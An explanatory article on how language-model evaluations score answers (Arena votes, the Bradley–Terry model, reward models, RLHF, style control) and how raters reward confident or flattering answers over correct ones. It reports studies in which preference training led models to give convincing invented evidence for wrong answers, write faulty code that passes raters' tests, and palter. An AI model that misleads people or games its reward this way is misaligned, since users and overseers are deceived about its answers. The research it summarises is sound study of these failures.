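# How evaluations of language models reward plausible answers, and how they could reward varied style and grounded content

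## How are the answers of language models scored?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Further training turns the base model into an assistant that replies "Paris". To do that training, and to compare the finished assistants, developers need scores they can use to rank answers.

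The quality of a language model's answer is hard to measure because many requests have no single right answer, and where one exists, checking it takes time. Common scores are therefore proxies for quality, and many of them partly measure plausibility, which is how right an answer looks to a reader or judge who has not checked it. A wrong answer can be much more plausible than a correct and original one.

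### Three kinds of score

The most direct way to score an answer is to ask a person. A preference rating is a judgement of which of two answers is better, or an overall quality score for one answer, for example from 1 to 5. Training mostly uses comparisons. Raters may compare answers on a finer scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the result to one chosen and one rejected answer.

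The best-known public source of such ratings is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site uses comparisons because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading scale. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that the voting options mix absolute and relative judgments. A vote of "both are bad" means that neither answer met the voter's minimum standard, while a vote for the left answer means only that the voter preferred it, and both answers could still be wrong. A vote also doesn't show that anybody checked the answers. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom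 and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters can miss errors when an answer sounds confident.

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also automate the judgement. A reward model is trained on preference ratings to predict them. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. An AI judge is a language model instructed in writing to score or compare answers, with no special training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: a mark out of ten for one answer, a choice between two answers, and a mark given with a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Lambert reprints a widely copied prompt for the two-answer format, with instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order and length. The prompt includes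 no facts to check the answers against, so the judge's assessment of accuracy depends on what it learned in training.

Some benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, such as multiple-choice exams or school mathematics problems, and a program marks the answers. In exact-match marking, the program searches the model's output for the right letter or final number. For code, it runs the model's code against tests. The main strength of this method is that a wrong answer gets zero, however polished it is. But a right answer in an unexpected format can also get zero, and the method only works where someone can write an answer key. It also favours guessing, because a blank answer usually gets zero, the same as a wrong one.

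### How a score shapes a model twice

Developers can train a model on any of these scores by adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Any trait that raises the score then becomes more common in the model's answers, whether or not the developers meant to reward it.

Developers also compete on leaderboards built from the same scores. Lambert describes "hillclimbing", in which a laboratory improves a model bit by bit on a few target benchmarks. Outsiders cannot know which public benchmarks a laboratory targeted and which it kept aside as an honest test. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, lets developers enter several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels. Unless the developer withdraws a variant, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on it. Arena reports the result privately and shares conversation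 data to help the developer improve the model. It tells voters in its *FAQ* that their feedback can influence which models "move forward".

This kind of selection affects a developer's models even if the developer never trains on votes. Suppose a company has five equally correct variants of a model and releases the one voters liked most. The released model will lean towards whatever the voters responded to, such as clarity or tidy formatting.

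### From votes to a ranking: the Bradley–Terry model

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. Averaging each model's wins would be unfair, since some models meet tougher opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns many pairwise votes into one strength score per competitor. If competitor *i* has strength $r_i$ and competitor *j* has strength $r_j$, then

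$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two models have strengths of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45 and 1/1.45 is 0.69, the stronger model should win 69% of their decisive votes. Strengths of 5.2 and 4.4 would give the same 69%, because only the difference counts. Equal strengths give 50%.

In practice the calculation goes the other way, from votes to strengths. If one model wins 69 of 100 votes against another, the difference in strength is the logarithm of the odds, ln(69/31), which is 0.8 again. With many models, a computer looks for the strengths that make all the recorded votes, taken together, most probable. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) sets this up as a logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the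 left-hand model's column, −1 in the right-hand model's column, and the winner as the outcome to predict.

The formula also predicts results between models that have never met. If a third model has strength 0, the model at 1.2 should beat it 77% of the time. These predictions require a chain of matches linking every model to every other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that they assume the sampled matches give an unbiased picture of how the models perform.

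The formula doesn't include voters' reasons for choosing an answer, so a vote for pleasant headings raises a model's strength in the same way as a vote for correct code.

Reward models use the same formula as Arena, but to score single answers instead of whole models. Each model on Arena has thousands of votes, whereas *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that an answer typically appears in only one comparison. One comparison is not enough to determine an answer's strength, so the reward model has to infer it from features of the text that tended to accompany wins in other comparisons.

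### From ratings to a trained model

Training on preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, follows a recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Current recipes have many more rounds, but the core is the same:

1. Developers take a base model and train it on example questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it.
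2. They have the model write two or more answers to each of many prompts (about 33,000 in InstructGPT's case), and raters mark which they prefer.
3. They train a reward model on those choices. For each pair, the training error is $-\ln P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$, with the probability taken from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 0.8 ahead, the error is 0.37. If it puts the chosen answer 0.8 behind, the error is 1.17, and the correction is larger.
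4. They let the model from step 1 answer fresh prompts, score every answer with the reward model, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

Step 4 needs a brake. A reward model is a proxy learned from comparisons and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "not an absolute measurement device". Outside the range of text that the raters saw, its numbers may mean little. Lambert lists what can happen when optimisation runs too far: repeated text, sudden switches of language, followable mathematical reasoning that ends in an absurd result. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood after step 1, which is itself close to the base model. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise, averaged over the model's own answers, is

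$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer with a reward of 2.0 is 50 times as probable as under the reference model, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 50, or 0.39, which leaves a reward of 1.61.

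Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective, in which the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Small differences in reward can therefore become large differences in frequency. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.5, then at $\beta$ = 0.25 the trained model gives the higher-scored answer about 7 times as often as the other, or 88% against 12%. At $\beta$ = 0.1, its share of the two rises to 99.3%.

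For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the final result, so the training signal comes directly from the answer key.

### What an answer can have besides a high score

Plausibility is easy to confuse with typicality, which is how predictable a text is. Typicality is usually measured by the probability a base model gives the text, so stock phrases score higher than unusual wording, whatever the content.

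An answer is grounded when identified sources, such as a supplied document, support its claims. Graders usually break an answer into single claims and check each one. *RankJudge* (2026) instructs its grader to count a claim as grounded when the reference text supports it directly, and to allow paraphrase and reasonable inference. The rubric in *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) explicitly fails claims that are plausible but have no specific evidence behind them.

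Factuality is whether an answer's claims are true of the world, regardless of any source supplied. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses the word this way, to mean agreement with world knowledge rather than with a given context. But usage varies. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) quotes a common definition of factuality that refers to reliable sources, and finds that "hallucination" and "faithfulness" are each used in several senses.

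An invented example shows how an answer can have some of the four properties and lack others. Someone asks for one sentence about a village museum, based on this note: "Opened 1931. Building was once an ice store." The year is a misprint for 1932, but the detail about the building is correct. Each answer below makes one claim about the year and one about the building.

| Answer | Plausibility | Typicality | Grounded claims | True claims |
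|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Since 1931, the museum has welcomed visitors to its home in a historic schoolhouse." | high | high | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| "The museum opened in 1931 in a former ice store." | fairly high | medium | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| "Ice lived here first; history moved in only in 1932." | lower | low | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The entries for plausibility and typicality are guesses, since measuring them would take real raters and a real base model. The claim counts follow from the note and the facts. A hurried rater would probably choose the schoolhouse sentence, although it is entirely invented. The plain sentence in the middle does best when checked against the note, even though it repeats the note's misprint. The odd sentence about ice does best only when checked against the facts. Its correct year would count against it in a grounding test, because the note does not contain that year.

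### Scoring one answer and scoring a set

Two further properties apply only to sets of answers. Stylistic diversity is variation in wording, sentence structure, tone and form. Semantic diversity is variation in ideas or content. In the museum case, the two ice-store sentences differ greatly in style but little in content. The schoolhouse sentence and the plain sentence are closer in style, but they differ more in content because one of them is wrong about what the building was.

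Nearly all the scores described so far apply to one answer at a time, and an evaluator then averages them. This average gives no credit for variety. Suppose a model answers ten requests for a birthday poem with the same poem, which scores 8 out of 10 each time. A model that writes ten different poems, scoring from 7 to 8, might average 7.5 and would rank lower. No mixture of answers can average higher than the single best-scored answer repeated every time. Repetition is fine for a person who wants one poem, but it is a poor result for someone who asked for ten ideas, or for ten people who each receive the same poem.

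A set score rates all the answers together. It might count how many clearly different poems score at least 7, which gives the repetitive model 1 and the varied model 10. Code benchmarks already use a simple set score called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. If a model always takes the same approach to a certain kind of problem, and that approach works on 60% of them, a second identical attempt adds nothing, so its pass@2 is 60%. If the model instead uses that approach once and then a different one that works on 50% of the problems, independently of the first, the average success rate per attempt falls to 55%, but pass@2 rises to 80%, because both approaches fail on only 20% of the problems. To benefit, the user still needs a way to tell which attempt worked.

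## Do human raters reward polish and confidence over correctness?

Human raters reward polish and confidence, sometimes at the expense of correctness. When two answers look alike and only one contains planted errors, raters usually pick the one without them. But they miss many errors, especially in confident text, so they can prefer a polished wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. How often this happens depends on how much time they have, what they already know, and whether they can check a source.

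### Confident wording and missed errors

In 2023 Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments on what an overall quality score measures. The first used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Crowdworkers checked these texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, and "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting information in the request. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then predicted the scores from the error marks with Lasso regression, which drops predictors that add little. The weight of each error type estimates how many points that error takes off the score.

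Six of the ten error types lowered the score. Refusals had the largest effect, while factual mistakes and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four types appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, so the experiment can't show whether raters care about them.

The crowdworkers also had trouble judging facts separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The swap made the answer irrelevant but didn't change whether its claims were true, yet crowdworkers marked it as having more factual errors. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected how crowdworkers judged the facts. A good first impression could presumably affect their judgement too.

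The second experiment varied the tone. The models received hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Another pair of instructions were for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 of these outputs, and the researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that were marked as containing a factual error.

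| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often as in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain why they had fewer errors, but doesn't explain why crowdworkers noticed more errors in them.

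The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took under three minutes, which left little time to look things up.

The researchers' own marks are an imperfect standard, since they designed the experiment and could probably recognise the tone they had asked for. That alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Their other result, a correlation of 0.68 between overall quality scores and rated assertiveness, is weaker evidence because good answers may sound more assertive.

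A later study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), compared human and AI advisers who tried to sway people taking a quiz. The humans used hedging words about 40% more often than the models. The paper suggests that people trusted the models more partly because of their emphatic style, but that this style may backfire when quiz-takers know the advice is wrong.

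### How much an error costs in a vote

Paid crowdworkers might care less about errors than people who ask their own questions. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,200 votes from Arena. They defined 29 properties of an answer, such as being friendly, admitting limits or having no severe errors, and had GPT-4-Turbo rate both answers in each pair on nearly all of them. For each property, the answer that was ahead got +1, the one behind got −1, and equal answers got 0. A logistic regression then gave each property a weight, which works like a difference in strength in the Bradley–Terry formula.

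When two answers were otherwise equal, human raters had a 63% chance of preferring the one with fewer severe errors, averaged over different kinds of request. The chance was 52% for fewer moderate errors and 49% for fewer minor errors. GPT-4-Turbo had a 76% chance of preferring the answer with fewer severe errors.

Voters clearly disliked answers that admitted limits, especially in casual conversation and in reply to unsafe requests. In the 388 cases where the user had expressed an opinion, voters liked support for that opinion more than any other property of an answer. When a request contained a mistake or a bias, voters paid little attention to whether the answer corrected it.

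These figures depend on how accurately GPT-4-Turbo finds errors. Four of the researchers reviewed the errors it flagged and agreed with 85% of them. When the model wrongly flags an error, a voter who rightly disregards it appears insensitive to errors. The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo as a voter is also partly circular, because it measures how closely the model's votes match its own error labels.

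Votes on answers with citations show more directly what voters check. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on models that search the web. Citations that supported the claim they followed raised an answer's chances of winning (a regression weight of 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. In *OmniScientist* (2025), when two literature reviews clearly differed in their number of citations, that difference almost determined the vote.

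Other studies of research questions found that voters were more careful. Voters in *SciArena* (2025) clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Voters can see such a mismatch in the answer itself, but they have to open a real source to check whether it supports a claim.

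### Votes on current models

Anyone who visits Arena can rate models there. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, instead recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, spread across groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. In their project, HUMAINE (DIVERSE in an earlier version), each participant talked to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns, on a topic they chose. Participants then compared the models on four qualities and overall, and could declare a tie on any comparison.

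Raters declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on "trust, ethics and safety", a category that includes reliability, but in only 10% on the overall winner. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they chose an overall winner despite declaring a tie on trust, ethics and safety. They found differences in style easier to tell apart. In every age group, 17–20% of comparisons on communication style were ties. On task performance and reasoning, the rate rose from 32% among people aged 18–34 to 39% among those over 55.

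The 65% does not show that people ignored reliability. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been about equally safe, or that ordinary chats rarely reveal such differences. Most conversations (71.5%) were requests for information, and a participant who didn't know the answer and didn't look it up had little basis for judging one model more reliable.

Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, has since extended the project to 51 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 votes with a clear winner, up to June 2026. An AI judge scored the conversations for features such as flattery and how well an answer achieved the user's goal. The analysis estimated how each feature changed the odds of winning, allowing for the general strength of the two models. In an otherwise even contest, an answer one standard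 deviation ahead in achieving the user's goal had a 56% chance of winning (odds ratio 1.28). The same lead in flattery gave a 53% chance (1.12). A lead in calibration, which means expressing no more confidence than is justified, reduced the chance to 48% (0.91). Longer answers had no advantage.

Prolific also found that more effective answers that were neither longer nor more flattering outnumbered less effective but wordier or more flattering ones among the winners by about 2.5 to 1. That counts against the idea that voters mostly reward surface polish. However, the AI judge scored whether an answer achieved the user's goal, not whether it was accurate, so a convincing wrong answer could count as effective. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, earned top marks for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half of the ranking. Prolific attributes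 their low ranking to a careful, clinical tone.

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) also found that raters liked substance. Among 1,394 people from 74 countries, reasoning and nuance were the strongest predictors of a high rating. The paper reports that a 10-point rise in the probability that an answer shows these qualities raises its odds of coming first by 18%, although the published coefficient of 1.036 implies about 11%. A text classifier measured both qualities from the wording, so an answer could score highly for reasoning and still reach the wrong conclusion.

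### Does training on ratings make wrong answers more convincing?

Training amplifies small differences in reward, so even a shift from 50% to 53% for flattery can have a large effect. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, then at $\beta$ = 0.1 the odds of 1.12 would grow to about 3. A fully trained model would give the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers, one standard deviation apart in flattery, about three times as often as the other. The odds for achieving the user's goal would grow too, from 1.28 to about 12.

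Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on such signals misleads people. They trained small models either to answer questions about long passages, by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, or to write programs. The question-answering models were rewarded by a reward model built from either Arena votes or people's judgements of such arguments, and the programming models were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. The researchers then showed outputs from before and after training to 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

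The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

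Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote. Raters put in at least as much effort as before, taking 558 seconds per program instead of 540.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off after fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions then lacked the information needed to answer them. The reward models received none of the passage. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on Arena votes with a newer model and the full passages, and the model's accuracy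 rose from 49% to 72%. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, because real raters can't read long sources either, though their paper doesn't mention this.

The critics did not repeat the human study or the other two training runs. Their objection concerns how the model came to write misleading arguments, and doesn't change the evidence on how raters reacted to them. Experienced readers accepted 70% of the wrong answers, even though they could see the passage and had money at stake. The question-answering results are therefore good evidence that people can be fooled under time pressure, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to fool them. The programming result has fewer known flaws, although the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

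*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate training experiment. After preference training, more than 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, unverified claims, vague qualifiers, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with selected true statements) all became more common. These counts describe the language of the answers, not whether readers believed them.

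### When is it reasonable to reward polish?

Some of these preferences make sense. A refusal doesn't help the person who asked, so a low score for refusals or admitted limits needn't be a bias. But when the model doesn't know the answer, the low score trains it to invent one. Preferring clarity also makes sense, because clarity helps people find mistakes. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, the trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own few tests.

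Style can also be a fair clue to correctness. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, answers in complex language contained fewer factual errors than answers in simple language, so trusting technical wording would have made a rater slightly more accurate. Trusting an assertive tone would have made a rater less accurate. Training can make even a good clue less reliable, because a model can learn the wording without the knowledge that usually goes with it.

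Researchers can test whether people value correctness separately from whether they can detect it by keeping the style fixed and changing only the facts. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with pairs of long factual answers, planting one to three wrong names, dates or numbers in one answer of each pair. Three annotators chose the more accurate answer about 63% of the time, chose the less accurate one about 19% of the time, and called a tie 18% of the time. They evidently preferred accuracy when they noticed the difference, but they often didn't notice it.

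### Which rating set-ups find more errors?

Time is the most obvious limit. Reading a 5,000-token passage at ordinary speed takes about 15 minutes, five times as long as Wen and colleagues allowed. Groups of three to five people produced the answer key for the same questions with no time limit. None of the experiments here varied only the time, so the size of its effect is unknown.

Expertise also matters, at least for judging emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations where experts identified a reply as dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had people rate how far emotional-support replies soothe, reframe or endorse what the user said. Agreement on these three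 qualities was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 between experts, and 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 between lay raters. The two sets of figures come from different statistics and samples, so only the broad contrast is meaningful. Neither study tested factual errors.

Raters can also judge answers with the source beside them. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters saw the relevant background along with two final answers. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%). With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 82%, and the test had no comparison group without the background.

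An easier change is to ask raters about specific errors before asking for an overall score. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the group that first went through an error list gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely than the other group's scores did in almost every category. But an error list only helps with errors that raters can find. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model suggested possible errors in summaries, and people checked each suggestion against the source text. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their source, 128 contained errors.

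Human annotations also need checking. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 passages that human annotators had marked in tasks such as error-finding and judged only 45% of the marks correct, even though some of the crowdworkers had passed a qualification test.

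## Can rankings be corrected for length, formatting and tone?

If longer or better-formatted answers tend to win votes, a regression can estimate the size of that advantage and remove it from the ranking. Arena does this by default on its text leaderboard, and the correction can move a model by ten places or more. But the regression doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, and it corrects only for the style features it includes.

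### How style control works

In 2024 Li and colleagues added a correction called style control to the Bradley–Terry regression behind Arena's ranking. The regression then also includes four differences between the two answers: their length in tokens, and their numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

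Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' strengths, $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the four differences in style, and each coefficient $\gamma$ measures how strongly the votes follow that difference. The strengths and coefficients are estimated together, but the corrected ranking uses only the strengths, which predict which model would win if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of its style only because that style varies from answer to answer. Suppose model A usually writes longer answers than model B, but B writes longer ones on some prompts. If B does better than usual on those prompts, and the same happens across thousands of other pairings, the regression attributes the difference to length and subtracts that effect from A's usual advantage.

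Each difference is relative to the size of the two answers. For length, it is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length turns a 20-token gap into 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The last step is to standardise these values, so that a coefficient shows the effect of a lead of one standard deviation.

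Length mattered most. In the original version of *Does style matter?* (2024), published by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, lists have a coefficient of 0.111 when the regression includes only formatting. Adding length reduces it to 0.031, because long answers also tend to contain more lists. Correcting for both length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

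### Adding emoji and tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the correction to emoji and tone. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale and ignore the user's messages. The table compares their coefficients with those from 2024.

| Feature | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
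| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
| Emoji | – | −0.0039 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.0034 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.0428 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.0258 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.0146 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.0285 |

Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Emoji had almost no effect once the regression controlled for the other variables.

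Tone appears to have a much larger effect in the raw votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these win rates aren't adjusted for the length of the positive answers or the strength of the models that wrote them. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me".

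### What a coefficient means in votes

To turn 0.2381 into a probability, one has to know the scale of the length feature. Chen and colleagues built on the 2024 method but did not restate its scaling. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, fitted the same kind of regression to votes on chatbots that AI agents had trained. They describe the features as relative differences, standardised over all the votes, with coefficients in natural log-odds. If the 2025 regression kept that scaling, an answer one standard deviation ahead in length would win an otherwise even contest with a probability of

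$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2381}} = 55.9\%$$

The same lead in headers gives 50.7%.

These figures can understate the effect on a ranking. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. Its uncorrected lead in strength is ln(60/40), or 0.405. Subtracting 0.238 for length leaves 0.167, so A would win only 54% of votes between equally long answers. On the usual leaderboard scale, where 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 29.

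### Which leaderboards use such corrections?

Arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, who trace it to the 2024 method for length and formatting. Arena still publishes the uncorrected text ranking on a separate page. In August 2025 it returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without style control, because style affected votes on search answers differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

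The same technique can correct for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into side-by-side comparisons partway through. In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the chat's original model. Arena added one feature to the regression for each bias.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, adopted length-controlled win rates in 2024, before Arena introduced its own length correction. A length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the model would be expected to win if both answers were equally long. According to LMSYS, AlpacaEval divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and then applies the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A length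 difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and a difference of three becomes 0.995, so extra length beyond a certain point hardly changes the correction.

Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, collects votes from people already using the company's chat application. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties making up the rest. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to give long answers, fell from first place to fourth.

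Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. This correction may be too harsh, because the extra reasoning that causes the wait can also improve the answer. Scale AI found that it helped on harder prompts.

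### Does the correction remove bias or merit?

Correcting for length can also penalise useful content. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare result, and often better. If voters choose it for the reasoning, the regression still attributes part of the win to length and lowers the model's estimated strength. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and said it planned randomised trials. To isolate the effect of formatting, a trial could show voters the same text with and without headings. Isolating the effect of length is harder, because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

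Without such trials, researchers can at least check whether corrected rankings agree better with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did this for Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government, using more than 127,000 votes on 116 models. They corrected for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The correction moved 36 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with external benchmarks gave no evidence that the new ranking measured ability better. They therefore recommend publishing both rankings.

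This result means that a model's rise after correction is weak evidence that its answers are more accurate. The correction may still improve the ranking, though. Outside benchmarks mostly test things other than the everyday requests people bring to a voting site, so a better ranking of everyday answers might not match those benchmarks more closely.

*RSI Arena* tested what happens when developers can react to the votes. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, then received the voting records for their own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. For the chatbot that gained most in the second round, the median answer length rose from 61 tokens to 508, and the style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below. Across the ten chatbots, changes in human ratings were unrelated to changes in benchmark scores.

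An answer of 61 tokens is only two or three sentences, so many of the longer answers were probably more useful. The correction may also have been too small for such a large change in length. With about a thousand votes per round, Huang and colleagues could not estimate the effect of length precisely. Their length coefficient was 0.169 in the first round and 0.394 in the second, with wide margins of error. Either way, a developer could gain a lot on a style-controlled leaderboard by making very short answers longer.

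### What does the correction leave out?

A regression can correct only for the style features it includes. Arena's features do not include confident wording, even though raters in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues missed most of the errors in assertive answers. The 2025 tone labels don't fill this gap, because they measure how cheerful or critical a reply is, and a neutral reply can still express far too much certainty.

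The corrections also leave out vocabulary. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on the length of the answer. A lead of one standard deviation in this measure raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, enough to turn an even contest into a 54% chance of winning. Bold text (11.0%) and length (8.3%) had smaller effects in the same regression. These figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's coefficients, because their French study used absolute differences instead of relative ones.

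Whether a leaderboard should correct for vocabulary depends on what its ranking is for. Varied wording may distract voters from the content, or it may be part of what makes an answer good. If a leaderboard controls for vocabulary, a model no longer gains rank from richer wording, even though voters like it.

A single coefficient also averages over different kinds of requests. Extra length may help in a travel plan but annoy someone who only asked for the date of an event, yet the standard regression applies the same correction to both. In the French votes, bold text mattered much less in conversations with several turns than in single exchanges. Voters in Prolific's HUMAINE project, unlike Arena's, did not favor longer answers, so a coefficient from one site can't be assumed to apply to another.

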